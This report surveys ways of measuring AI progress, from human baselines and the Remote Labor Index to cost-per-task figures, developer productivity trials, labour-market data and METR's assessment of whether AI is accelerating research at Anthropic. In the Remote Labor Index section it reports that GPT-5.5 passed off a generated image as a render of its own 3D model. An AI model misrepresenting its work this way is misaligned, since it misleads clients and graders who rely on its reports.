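Human participants' effort is harder to observe. A contractor paid by the hour to solve an artificial puzzle may give up sooner than someone whose job depends on solving a problem, and some people enter open contests for fun. Critics of human baselines are right that low human effort makes AI look better than it is. Evaluators can respond by paying for results and allowing several attempts.

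It is also difficult to give people and AI the same tools and time without making the comparison artificial. Metaculus gives its professionals three days and a place to talk, while a bot can read far more news than any of them in an hour. Forcing people to work at a bot's pace would measure very little. Evaluators who want to know whether AI could replace a service should let each side work in its normal way and report the cost. Those studying a particular skill should match the conditions as closely as they can.

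Graders add their own preferences, even in a blind comparison. Polished formatting can sway a grader who has little time to check the figures, and AI-produced work often has a recognisable style. On GDPval, human experts agreed with one another about 71% of the time, so some of a model's wins and losses depend on who graded the work. Costa treats human ratings as a measuring instrument in their own right and points to statistical models that separate the quality of a piece of work from a grader's severity and from the habit of giving everyone middling marks. These models require several graders for each piece of work, which is expensive when each comparison can take an hour.

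As experts use AI more, a human baseline may stop meaning the same thing over time. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that gave participants eight hours of working time to speed up a training script. People with Claude Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match the eight-hour result of people with the older Opus 4.6. Experts who use AI can therefore become about 1.8 times as fast just by switching assistants, which raises the baseline. An AI that improved by the same factor would seem to have made no progress against them.

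Barring human experts from using AI keeps the baseline stable, but that baseline gradually stops reflecting how anyone works, and people who have come to rely on AI may do worse without it than earlier experts did. The ban is also hard to enforce when contractors work at home. Evaluators therefore need two human groups, one working without AI to track the long-term trend and one using current tools to show whether AI alone still does worse than a person using it.

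Finally, comparisons with professionals saturate, like any other test, once AI wins nearly all of them. Evaluators can then compare models with each other. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists GDPval-AA, a variant of OpenAI's test. The original version of GDPval-AA had an AI judge pick the better of two models' products and turned the results into a chess-style rating. Such a rating has no ceiling, but it no longer shows how far the models are from a professional, and the AI judge may be biased.

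Forecasting works better as a measure once AI surpasses the best people, because forecasts can still be scored against what happens. The bots' score relative to the professionals can rise well above zero, limited only by how much predictable information the professionals fail to use.

### What a sound human baseline records

Costa recommends that researchers building a human baseline define the population and its expertise, give people tools and time budgets that match the AI's, keep repeated observations and their uncertainty, and document whom they excluded. He warns against treating one historical score as a constant for all humans. *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency* (Wei, Paskov and colleagues, 2025) reached similar conclusions. It turned principles from measurement theory into a checklist and found shortcomings when it applied the checklist to 115 published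 baselines.

ErnestScribbler found that including the uncertainty in the human times widens METR's confidence intervals for time horizons by 14%. He could estimate this, and the effect of the failed human attempts, only because METR had kept data on individual attempts.

If a measure is meant to last through several generations of AI, evaluators should also retest human experts. The average scores of GPQA's two expert groups differ by more than 11 points, which testing only the first group would not have revealed. A small panel of experts could retake part of the test every year to show whether expert performance had changed. Keeping the experts' finished work would also let later graders compare it with the output of newer AI systems.

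## Economic measures

Customers compare AI with people when they decide whom to pay. A firm that needs a logo designed or a program repaired pays for the finished result, whether a reasoning model, a team of agents or a freelancer produced it. Money and hours of work therefore seem like good units for measuring AI progress even when the way AI is built changes.

Money as a unit doesn't depend on how AI is built, but the same amount of money can reflect different levels of ability. A developer that halves its prices and sells twice as much earns the same revenue. Sales also depend on who has heard of the product, who may legally buy it, and whether the seller has enough chips to run it. These factors barely affect scores on a test made of real paid work, but they can easily outweigh the effect of AI's abilities on national employment figures.

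### Freelance projects, judged as a client would judge them

The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, and the company Scale AI built the Remote Labor Index (RLI) from work that people had already done. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes the index's 240 projects, which cover fields such as architecture, game development and data analysis. Most came from freelancers on the platform Upwork. Each project includes a brief, the files the freelancer worked from, the finished product, and the hours and price the freelancer reported. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200. Some took more than 100 hours, and the whole set cost just under $144,000.

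The AI agent gets the brief and files and must deliver everything the brief asks for. Three evaluators compare its work with the freelancer's, and each judges whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The majority decides, and the automation rate is the share of accepted projects. Mazeika and colleagues tried detailed checklists first, but a design could satisfy every item and still fall short of professional standards.

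In October 2025, the best agent, Manus, got 2.5% of the projects accepted. Many failures were crude, such as an 8-second video for a client who wanted 8 minutes. The rate has since risen quickly. In this table, the project counts follow from the percentages:

| Published | Agent | Projects accepted | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 6 | 2.5% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 15 | 6.3% |
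| July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 20 | 8.3% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 38 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 50 | 20.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 51 | 21.3% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 99 | 41.3% |

The last figure comes from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) dates it to November 9 and identifies the two rival models. With 240 projects, chance alone could move a 41% rate by about 6 points either way, so Fable 5.2's lead is real, but the one-project gap between Opus 5.5 and Astra could be chance.

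The projects and the freelancers' products stayed the same throughout, so nobody has to link an old test to a new one, but the set-up changed. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the official leaderboard, gives an original spending limit of $30 per project. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the July tests allowed $50, or $150 for Fable 5, whose tokens cost more. Agents also got up to 24 hours, a desktop with more than 30 professional programs, and a second agent that criticised each draft until it accepted one or the money ran out. The center published no score for an older model in the new set-up, so the rise from 2.5% to 15.8% reflects better models, better equipment and more money in unknown proportions.

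The July update also shows that switching from human to AI grading that month would have made progress look much faster than it was. The center built an AI judge and adjusted it until its overall acceptance rate for four older models matched the human evaluators' 3.3%. The judge then accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, two to three times as many as the human evaluators did. GPT-5.5 had presented a picture from an image generator as a render of its own 3D model, which only a judge able to open and inspect the 3D model could catch. The AI judge still ranked the AI models almost correctly.

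Human grading is slow, though. Each judgment takes an average of 11.4 minutes and each project needs three, so grading one agent takes about 137 hours of evaluators' time. Regulation can also interrupt the tests. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains that American export controls stopped the test of Fable 5 after 218 projects, which is why early accounts gave it 16.1%. Apart from such delays, the RLI hardly lags, because evaluators can test a model before anyone has bought it.

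The RLI leaves out physical work and projects that involve talking to the client or working in a team, so even a high score wouldn't mean that AI could do a freelancer's whole job. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect progress on the RLI and similar tests, including GDPval, to go with real usefulness, but consider the tasks too self-contained for high scores to imply full automation.

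### What a finished task costs

The automation rate counts a $100 logo and a $10,000 building design equally. Mazeika and colleagues therefore also add up the prices of the accepted projects. Manus's came to $1,720, or 1.2% of the total, so it had succeeded mostly on cheap ones. They also calculate "autoflation", the percentage by which AI lowers the cost of the whole set:

autoflation = 1 − (sum of the cheapest successful option for each project ÷ sum of the freelancers' prices)

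Suppose three projects cost $200, $600 and $1,200, and an agent can do only the first, for $20. The lowest total cost falls from $2,000 to $1,820, so autoflation is 9%, although the automation rate is 33%. This calculation holds only if the customer knows in advance which projects the agent will get right. A real customer also pays for the agent's failed attempts and for someone to detect them.

The simplest measure that includes failures is the total cost divided by the number of tasks solved. Kryukov and Petrov (2026) ran each model 63 times across 21 tasks in Ruby on Rails, a framework for building websites.

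| Model | Runs solved | Cost of all 63 runs | Cost per solved run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) | 57 | $146 | $2.56 |
| Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | 58 | $120 | $2.07 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) | 58 | $75 | $1.29 |

The price at fixed performance stays meaningful when the way AI is built changes, because it includes whatever tokens, attempts and tools a model needed. The price of nearly the same performance halved in about three months. This measures how quickly an existing ability gets cheaper, not how far the best models have advanced.

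The best available performance can get more expensive at the same time. *Behold Mythos!* reports that Fable 5 cost twice as much as Opus 4.8, Anthropic's previous flagship. Opus 5 followed about a month later, and *Claude Debuts Another Opus* describes it as cheaper to run than Fable 5 and better at many tasks. *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 averaged $26.54 and 45 minutes per task on a set of nine demanding tests. An analyst who tracks only the newest model's cost could conclude that AI is getting more expensive even as the cost of a fixed level of performance falls.

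To compare AI with a person's wage, the analyst has to add human labour to the AI's bill. If a customer tries the AI once, has someone check the result, and gives the task to a person when the AI fails, then on average:

cost = AI attempt + human check + (failure rate × price of a person doing the task)

In the example below, the success rates and the AI's costs for the programming task come from Kryukov and Petrov, and the acceptance rates for the freelance project come from the RLI. The example assumes that a programmer earns $60 an hour, needs two hours for the task and takes 15 minutes to check the AI's work. It also assumes that the freelance project is priced at $200, the RLI's median, that an AI attempt costs $50, and that checking costs $20.

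| | Programming, Fable 5 | Programming, Fable 5.1 | Freelance project, 15.8% accepted | Freelance project, 41.3% accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI attempt | $2.32 | $1.19 | $50.00 | $50.00 |
| Human check | $15.00 | $15.00 | $20.00 | $20.00 |
| Person redoing failures | $11.43 | $9.52 | $168.40 | $117.40 |
| Average total | $28.75 | $25.71 | $238.40 | $187.40 |
| Person from the start | $120.00 | $120.00 | $200.00 | $200.00 |

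The cost of AI for the programming task fell by half, but the total cost fell by only 11% because most of the money goes to people. This customer would now save more from faster checking than from cheaper tokens.

For the freelance project, an agent breaks even when its success rate equals the cost of the attempt and the check divided by the person's price, which is 70 ÷ 200, or 35%. An agent that succeeds 15.8% of the time makes the work more expensive, and one that succeeds 41.3% of the time makes it slightly cheaper. A customer with these costs would have had no reason to buy anything while the automation rate rose from 2.5% to 15.8%. Spending can therefore stay near zero for years while models steadily improve, then climb steeply even if the models don't improve any faster. Customers have different break-even points, which makes the rise more gradual, but sales still don't rise in proportion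 to ability.

The example also assumes that the checker catches every mistake, and a missed mistake can cost far more than the original task. Signal65, an analysis firm, points out that a model that gets 98.6% of single jobs right fails on 140 of every 10,000, and completes only about 90% of workflows that chain five steps.

Prices change for reasons unrelated to ability. A developer may sell below cost to win customers while investors are willing to fund the losses, or charge more when chips are scarce. Comparisons with human labor also depend on wages, so the same agent can be cheaper than a worker in Zurich but more expensive than one in Manila. Price data is available quickly, since price lists are public on the day of release and a test like Kryukov and Petrov's takes about a day. But a given level of performance has no price until some model reaches it, so prices can't provide a first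 warning.

### Timing developers with and without AI

A cheap, accurate agent could still fail to make people more productive if they spend the time it saves on instructions and corrections. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial that tests this directly. In early 2025, METR recruited 16 experienced programmers who had worked on their large open-source projects for an average of five years, and randomly assigned each of 246 tasks to be done with or without AI. Without random assignment, the programmers would have used AI on the tasks that suit it, and the two groups of tasks would have differed from the start.

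The developers took 19% longer with AI. They had predicted that it would make them 24% faster, and after the trial they still believed it had sped them up (The Decoder, *AI coding can make developers slower even if they feel faster*, 2025). That gap is a good reason not to rely on surveys in which workers estimate their own gains. The slowdown itself is less certain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2% to 40%, and it applies to experts working on code they knew well with early-2025 tools. Beginners or people working on unfamiliar projects may have had more to gain.

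In August 2025, METR began a second experiment with more developers and newer tools. METR (2026) reported in February that the results were unreliable, mainly because more developers refused to take part if they had to do some of their work without AI. Others left out tasks that they expected AI to speed up. Both choices remove the cases where AI helps most, so the measured speed-up is probably too small.

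This bias can be large. For example, if 20 tasks each take an hour without AI, and AI halves the time for ten of them but doesn't change the rest, the true saving is 25%. If developers keep eight of those ten tasks out of the trial, the measured saving on the remaining 12 is only about 8%.

The change from chat assistants to agents caused a second problem. Some developers now run several agents at once, so the time from the start to the end of a task no longer measures the work it took. Suppose a developer who needs an hour per task by hand supervises three agents working on one task each, and all three finish after two hours. The developer's output per hour has risen by half, but a trial that times single tasks would record that each one took twice as long. Hours are a neutral unit, but this way of counting them works only when people do one task at a time.

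METR now thinks AI probably speeds developers up, and by more than in early 2025, but it calls its data "only very weak evidence for the size of this increase" (quoted in Birchtree's *an update from the study that said devs were actually slower*). Some posts still reported that METR had found an 18% productivity boost, a misreading that *METR's developer productivity research* (2026) corrects. Plotting −19% and +18% as a trend relies on a second figure that METR itself doesn't trust.

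None of the substitutes for the trial has random assignment. METR's Amy Deng used 5,305 records of her colleagues' sessions with a coding agent to estimate an upper limit on the time saved, according to a list of METR's research notes. Epoch AI adapted her method to the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Three AI models estimated how long an experienced engineer would need to reproduce each accepted change by hand. By these estimates, one contributor's output for the day would have taken more than 24 hours by hand on a small but growing share of days. This method still works when someone runs several agents at once, because it measures the output instead of timing the person. However, the AI models may misjudge newer work, as the RLI's automated judge did, and developers might not have bothered to write the same changes without AI.

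Models change faster than trials can test them. METR ran its second experiment for about six months before reporting results, and by then the tools had changed again. Results also depend on how well participants have learned to use AI, so part of any improvement comes from practice. Trials are still the best evidence on whether people get more done, but they are rare. Only four of the 71 quantitative findings in Costa's record of AI progress came from field experiments.

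### Revenue and usage

Revenue reflects the judgment of millions of customers who spend their own money. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey of the field, found that in 2025 the revenue of leading AI developers grew historically fast and global corporate investment in AI more than doubled. Generative AI reached about 53% of the population within three years, spreading faster than the personal computer or the internet had.

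Revenue depends on adoption as well as ability. If the share of people who use a product doubles, revenue can double without any change in the model, and when nearly everyone has it, growth from this source stops even if the models are improving faster than ever. Prices also affect revenue. 虎嗅网's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026), from a Chinese business site, gives an example from freelance work. In the first quarter of 2026, Upwork had 90% more contracts for generative AI and creative production than a year before, but the average contract paid 13% less. Total earnings therefore rose by about 65%, but that total alone doesn't show that the number of contracts rose while average pay fell.

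Revenue also excludes the value people get for free. Stanford HAI estimates that the American consumer surplus from generative AI, the value to users beyond what they pay, was about $172 billion a year by early 2026. Such estimates depend on assumptions about what users would be willing to pay, so they give a rough idea of the surplus's size but are a poor basis for tracking change over time. Investment is an even less direct measure of current ability because it depends on what investors expect AI to earn, and it can fall sharply after a disappointing quarter even if the models improved.

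Usage data show what people do with AI. The Anthropic Economic Index sorts samples of conversations with Claude by the kind of work involved, and by whether users hand over a whole task or work through it with the model. A lasting shift towards handing over whole tasks would suggest that people trust the model with more work, but a new product that attracts programmers could also cause it. The data also cover only one company's customers.

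Counting tokens is simpler, but a token is a poor unit of work. A reasoning model may use thousands of tokens on a question that an older model answered in fifty, so consumption can rise sharply while people ask for the same amount of help. Tokens also combine different kinds of use. *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (Tsyvinski, 2026) analyzed two quadrillion tokens, about 2% of world consumption, and agents accounted for 1.1 quadrillion of them. Exposure to the growth in agent use predicted slower growth in a company's job advertisements, while exposure to AI use in general had no predictive power after accounting for agents. A chart of total tokens that spans the arrival of agents would therefore mix two activities that seem to have different economic effects.

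Developers can see their own usage within hours and revenue within weeks, while outsiders usually wait for quarterly figures or leaks. A chip shortage limits both usage and revenue, however good the models are. Legal restrictions on who may use a model can suddenly stop both, as the interrupted RLI test of Fable 5 suggests.

### Jobs and the demand for freelancers

Employment is the hardest of these measures to trace back to AI. Interest rates, trade policy and the hiring sprees of earlier years also affect it, so the evidence has to be indirect. Tsyvinski, for example, measured a company's exposure to AI by how closely its share price moved with weekly token use by agents, and compared this with 34.8 million American job advertisements. Companies one standard deviation more exposed had 2.1% lower growth in advertisements over the next six months and 3.2% lower over nine months. The effect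 was concentrated in non-senior jobs.

These results fit the idea that agents replace junior work first, and that the effect is delayed and still unfolding after nine months. But share prices reflect what investors believe. A company whose shares fall when agents become popular may cut hiring because investors have lost confidence in it, before any agent has done an employee's job.

Company statements are easier to collect. The Center for AI Safety's *The AI Wage Loss Dashboard Is Live* cites a count by the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas in which employers attributed more than 100,000 American job cuts to AI in the first half of 2026. But employers choose which reasons to give. AI is a more flattering reason than weak sales, and a company that fears bad publicity may not mention AI at all. The count therefore changes with what companies are willing to announce as well as with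 what AI can do.

Freelance markets react faster, because a client who no longer needs a freelancer stops posting projects. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) summarises a study by two UCLA researchers, which covered about 2.26 million Upwork contracts from January 2021 to March 2026. Demand fell by about 7% in the categories most exposed to language models. Education, experience and client ratings predicted who got hired less well than before, while the hourly rate predicted it better, which suggests that clients saw less reason to pay extra for skill. 虎嗅网, using figures from the data company Vollna, reports much larger falls in the number of posted projects in 2025, of 32% for writing and 20% for translation. In the first half of 2026, entry-level projects fell by 29.3%, but the whole market fell by 19.1%, so much of the decline may have had causes that affected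 everyone on the platform.

Most of the RLI's projects also came from Upwork, so the test can be compared unusually closely with the market it imitates. When writing projects on Upwork were down by a third, the best agent could complete 2.5% of the RLI to a client's standard. These figures are compatible because the RLI tests whether an agent can do a whole project alone, whereas a client with a chatbot can write a product description without hiring anyone and accept a slightly worse result. Upwork's management told investors that AI was mainly hurting contracts of $500 or less. For simple jobs, demand fell well before the automation rate rose, so scores on an economic test don't necessarily rise before demand falls, even when the test is built from the market's own projects.

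New demand makes total freelance spending harder to interpret. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, found that AI-related projects had larger budgets and involved more hours. Both companies benefit from this finding, but it is plausible, since clients can afford more ambitious projects when parts of them become cheap. Total spending might then rise while AI takes over much of the older work, and the total alone would not show that change.

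### When the strongest model isn't for sale

All the market figures have a serious gap because a developer can keep its best model for its own use, and the model's work then produces no sales, no customer data and no job losses elsewhere. Anthropic's staff accepted eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, according to Kwa (2026). *Anthropic opens its numbers as the checks take shape* (Linford, 2026) cites the company's statement that Claude leads 26% of its AI research. No customer pays directly for the code or the research. Safety researchers worry most about a model quickly improving its successors, and that could be well under way before it showed up in revenue.

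Scarce computing power makes this worse, because a developer that moves chips from customers to its own research may have to raise prices or limit use. Its sales growth could then slow just as its research speeds up. An observer who read slower sales growth as stalled progress would miss the faster research, which is the most important change.

Economic data help forecasters avoid overestimating AI's practical effects from its benchmark scores. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a "productivity paradox", in which AI passes one benchmark after another while its economic effects seem to grow more slowly. On tasks from Epoch AI's own work, the two best models in October scored 65% of the available points, yet even the newer models in Hong's later round fell short of the standard for employees. A forecaster with only an index or a time horizon could easily have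 expected better results.

This reply is correct, but it doesn't answer the objection. Economic data can show that a rise in test scores has not yet changed real work, but they can't rule out a jump in the capabilities of a model that outsiders never see, so a lack of market reaction is weak evidence of safety.

The objection is weaker for the measures closest to the model. Evaluators could run the RLI on an unreleased system, calculate its cost per accepted project and time researchers as they use it, all without any sales. Developers would have to give evaluators access or publish the results themselves while the model was still internal.

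## Measuring whether AI is speeding up AI research

A model used only by its developer's own researchers brings in no sales, but its work should affect how fast later models improve. If AI does useful research on AI, capability should rise faster than before, given the same growth in staff and computing power. The rate of progress can therefore serve as a warning, because scores can start to rise faster while every model measured is still safe.

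AI capabilities can improve faster for reasons other than AI speeding up the research. The Epoch Capabilities Index has risen about twice as fast since reasoning models arrived in 2024, when coding agents were too weak to be a plausible cause. A company can also speed up progress by hiring more people or buying more chips. Anyone who finds a speed-up still has to work out what caused it, which is much harder.

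### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety commitments, contains a threshold for automated research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two ways to reach it. One is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, and Anthropic doesn't think its newest model is close to that. The other is a doubling of the pace of progress, so that one year brings as much improvement as two years would have at the baseline rate.

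Anthropic compares the current pace with the pace it would expect without significant help from AI, and with the fastest pace it sustained before AI helped much. A doubling counts only if automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of it and the trend looks likely to speed up further if it continues. Anthropic can count a doubling it expects as well as one it has observed.

On November 2, 2026, while preparing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. It then published an assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest model, which concluded with some uncertainty that the model did not meet the threshold. On November 10, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models. Zinner points out that this claim is compatible with the assessment, which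 covered only one model, because the claim is about where the company's research is going.

### How the choice of dates changes the result

The calculation itself is simple:

speed-up = points gained per year in the later period ÷ points gained per year in the baseline period

Suppose a developer's best model scores 100 points at the start, 105 after 6 months, 110 after 12, 118 after 18, 128 after 24 and 138 after 30. An analyst can get quite different answers from these six scores:

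| Baseline period | Later period | Baseline rate | Later rate | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Months 0–12 | Months 18–30 | 10 a year | 20 a year | 2.0 |
| Months 0–12 | Months 12–30 | 10 a year | 18.7 a year | 1.9 |
| Months 0–18 | Months 18–30 | 12 a year | 20 a year | 1.7 |
| Months 12–18 | Months 18–30 | 16 a year | 20 a year | 1.25 |

Anthropic's wording suggests using the fastest baseline, which gives the lowest ratio, but someone still has to decide whether six months at 16 points a year counts as sustained.

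The policy's two baselines can also give different results. Suppose a new training method adopted in month 12 would have raised the developer's pace from 10 to 16 points a year by itself, and AI assistance then raised it to 20. The pace has doubled compared with the past, but it is only 1.25 times what it would have been without AI. The second comparison is the right one for judging AI's contribution, but it requires knowing the pace without AI, which nobody can observe.

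The speed-up also depends on the index's formula, which decides how large a step each point is.

### What METR found at Anthropic

METR had unusually good access to Anthropic when it tried to measure the speed-up. According to Bot Mutiny's news summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's researchers spent eleven weeks at the company, from mid-August to late October, putting in the equivalent of about 2.5 full-time employees. They interviewed staff about fifteen times and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, note that most of what the public knows about the risks of this speed-up comes from AI companies, so an outside check is rare.

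METR bases its main estimate on the AECI, Anthropic's in-house version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, AECI scores have grown 1.9 times as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025. The 95% confidence interval is 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable analyses give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. After considering other evidence too, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks, but it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

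The speed-up falls to 1.4 when the calculation includes models from all developers. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations from METR. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the rise since then, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of its rivals. The baseline may also contribute. OpenAI released its first reasoning models during METR's baseline period, so the industry-wide baseline already includes some of the faster growth.

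The baseline is 19 months long, but short accounts of the result tend to describe it imprecisely. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, describes it as the twelve months before October 2025, and Chan and Huamani describe it as the pace a year earlier. The length of a baseline can change the answer, as in the example above.

The public can check very little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion. METR took no payment but received free tokens from Anthropic, and it acknowledges that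 it could lose access in future if it criticises redactions. One member of the team declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

### Why unreleased models matter

In spring 2026, someone with only public data could have explained the acceleration as a single jump. Anthropic's AECI trend up to Claude Opus 4.6 rose by about 13.6 points a year. Claude Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above that trend, which put it about five months ahead. Opus 4.7 then scored only 1 point above the trend, within the margin of error, which was consistent with no change for the rest of Anthropic's models.

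*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of that jump, suggests two causes unrelated to AI doing research. Mythos may belong to a new, larger class of model, in which case the analysis predicts that later models will return to a slower pace as training compute falls back to its trend. Anthropic may also tune its models more heavily to its internal benchmarks, which would inflate its own index compared with Epoch AI's.

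A one-time jump in scores and a steeper slope look the same when they first appear. Six months later, a developer still on the old slope should have gained about 7 more points. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) puts METR's new slope at about 29 points a year, so a developer on that slope should have gained more than 14 points in the same period. Public releases provide few data points for telling the two apart, and their dates depend on business and safety decisions as well as on when the models were ready. Results from internal models add data points after the jump and show how far the research had progressed.

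Including the internal models raises the estimated speed-up from about 1.7, the figure in an earlier Anthropic document, to about 1.9. This change is small compared with the width of METR's interval. But Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the added models rule out the possibility that Mythos was a one-off step and the pace then stayed as it was.

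METR's graph could reflect both a jump and a steeper slope. When dprkay, a forum commenter, had an AI model refit the graph without the mid-sized Sonnet models, a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one matched the data quite well. A new model's effect on the pace of research should arrive late, because researchers need time to learn to use the model and training its successor takes months. When the new slope started ten weeks after an early version of Mythos Preview, it was 1.69 times the old one.

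The result also depends on which models are included. The Opus models alone have a recent slope of 34.8 points a year, steeper than that of the Mythos models. At that rate Opus would soon overtake Mythos, so it is probably catching up by learning from Mythos's outputs. Two of the unreleased models have the same dates as public ones and score within 1.7 points of them, or about three weeks of progress. dprkay thinks they are versions of those public models, which would make them poor independent evidence.

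Outsiders can't retest any of these systems. They have to trust the company's scores on a partly private set of benchmarks, which METR describes as increasingly saturated.

### A new training method, or AI doing the research?

METR guesses that AI accounts for a majority of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, and calls this judgment substantially uncertain. At 1.9 times the old rate, Anthropic's extra progress is 0.9 of the baseline. If AI supplies 80% of that, or 0.72, Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.18 times the old rate without AI. AI would then have made Anthropic's progress about 1.6 times as fast as it would otherwise be, which is well short of a doubling even though the pace has nearly doubled compared with Anthropic's past.

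A simpler explanation, in which AI's help plays little part, is that Anthropic may have benefited from large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI did. In November 2026, the blogger nostalgebraist broke the public index down by company in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. The industry's acceleration in 2024 came from OpenAI, while Anthropic's models showed no such change at the time. Anthropic's own curve steepened in late 2025, by a similar factor of about two. Each company sped up once, so the frontier has not doubled its pace twice, as it should have if reasoning models had caused one doubling and AI's help with research another.

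This reading fits the public data well and requires no new cause. Its weak point is timing, because Anthropic was already selling models with extended reasoning in early 2025. The explanation therefore depends on how much reinforcement learning Anthropic did, and only Anthropic can say when that amount rose.

METR and Anthropic concede part of the argument. METR thinks that factors other than AI probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025. In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic was fairly confident that such factors caused the 2025 speed-up, but also believed that its models had been a key factor in sustaining the faster pace, according to Zinner. A new method yields its easiest gains first, so on this account progress would have slowed again if AI hadn't helped researchers find the harder ones.

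OpenAI's history counts against that account. As nostalgebraist describes it, the trend stayed roughly straight after the 2024 break, when agents could do little research. A training method can apparently sustain a faster pace for quite a while on its own. The 80% depends mainly on whether Anthropic's method would have done so.

Progress at each stage of training could help distinguish the explanations. A better method of reinforcement learning should speed up progress in that stage, while faster researchers should also make pretraining more efficient. METR saw estimates of algorithmic progress and other intermediate measures, but Anthropic redacted them, and the public version gives no figures for individual stages. The shape of the progress curve would also help. If AI's contribution compounds, the slope should keep rising, and other developers who use strong agents should see a second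 acceleration. If the cause is a single change of method, each company's slope should rise once and then stay constant.

Inputs are easier to check. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, though a shift of compute from pretraining to reinforcement learning within the same total could have. Hiring could also have contributed. Of the 11 researchers quoted in the assessment, dprkay counts two who mentioned hiring. One called it the biggest factor, and the other called it one of the two biggest. Another researcher favoured an explanation other than AI, which Anthropic redacted.

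METR also reports that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself, although researchers described "signs of life." If AI caused most of the acceleration, it did so by assisting people who still made the main decisions. It may also have helped them develop and scale up the new training methods, in which case the two explanations overlap.

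Publishing the redacted material might not end the dispute. METR writes that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) notes that METR cited no decisive evidence of the cause of the acceleration.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes regular measurements of the share of AI research that AI performs, how well people oversee the company's agents, and how it divides its computing power, which is close to what Anthropic stopped METR from checking. The share of research that AI performs is useful to know, but it doesn't measure speed. If coding takes up half of a researcher's time and AI does all of it instantly, the researcher gets at most twice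 as much done, however large AI's share of the work has become.

### How much faster the researchers would have to be

Attribution can also be tested from the other end, by asking how much AI speeds up researchers and whether that is enough to explain the faster progress. Cotra sets out the reasoning. Effective compute grows through larger training runs and better algorithms, and researchers mainly affect the algorithms. If *r* is the growth from training compute divided by the growth from algorithms, before any speed-up, then:

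overall speed-up = 1 + (speed-up of algorithms − 1) ÷ (1 + r)

To double the overall rate of progress, algorithms have to improve 2.5 times as fast if *r* is 0.5, and 3 times as fast if *r* is 1. This matches Cotra's range of 2.5 to 3, which she widens to 2 to 3 because the size and cause of the speed-up are uncertain.

Researchers also need computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that labour and experiment compute matter about equally, so algorithmic progress rises with the square root of labour when compute doesn't change. For algorithms to improve 2 to 3 times as fast, researchers would then have to work 4 to 9 times as fast. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones more quickly, so she estimates that researchers would have to work roughly 10 times as fast.

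The same formula can be run backwards, from published estimates of how much AI helps researchers to the overall speed-up they imply. This table uses values of *r* from a half to 1 and leaves out the growing difficulty of finding ideas:

| Speed-up of researchers | Who gives a figure like this | Implied overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | Respondents to a METR survey, for March 2026 | 1.2–1.3 |
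| 4 times | One reading of Anthropic's claim about Mythos | 1.5–1.7 |
| 12 times | Anthropic staff, informally | 2.2–2.6 |

METR's attribution, in which AI makes progress about 1.6 times as fast, therefore requires AI to make researchers roughly 4 times as fast, which is a demanding figure. According to Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Anthropic would have to be indifferent between having its AI and having every technical employee do four hours of work, including meetings and thinking, in each hour without it. The paper considers it very unlikely that Anthropic had reached this level when Mythos Preview was new. Better models since then could have changed that.

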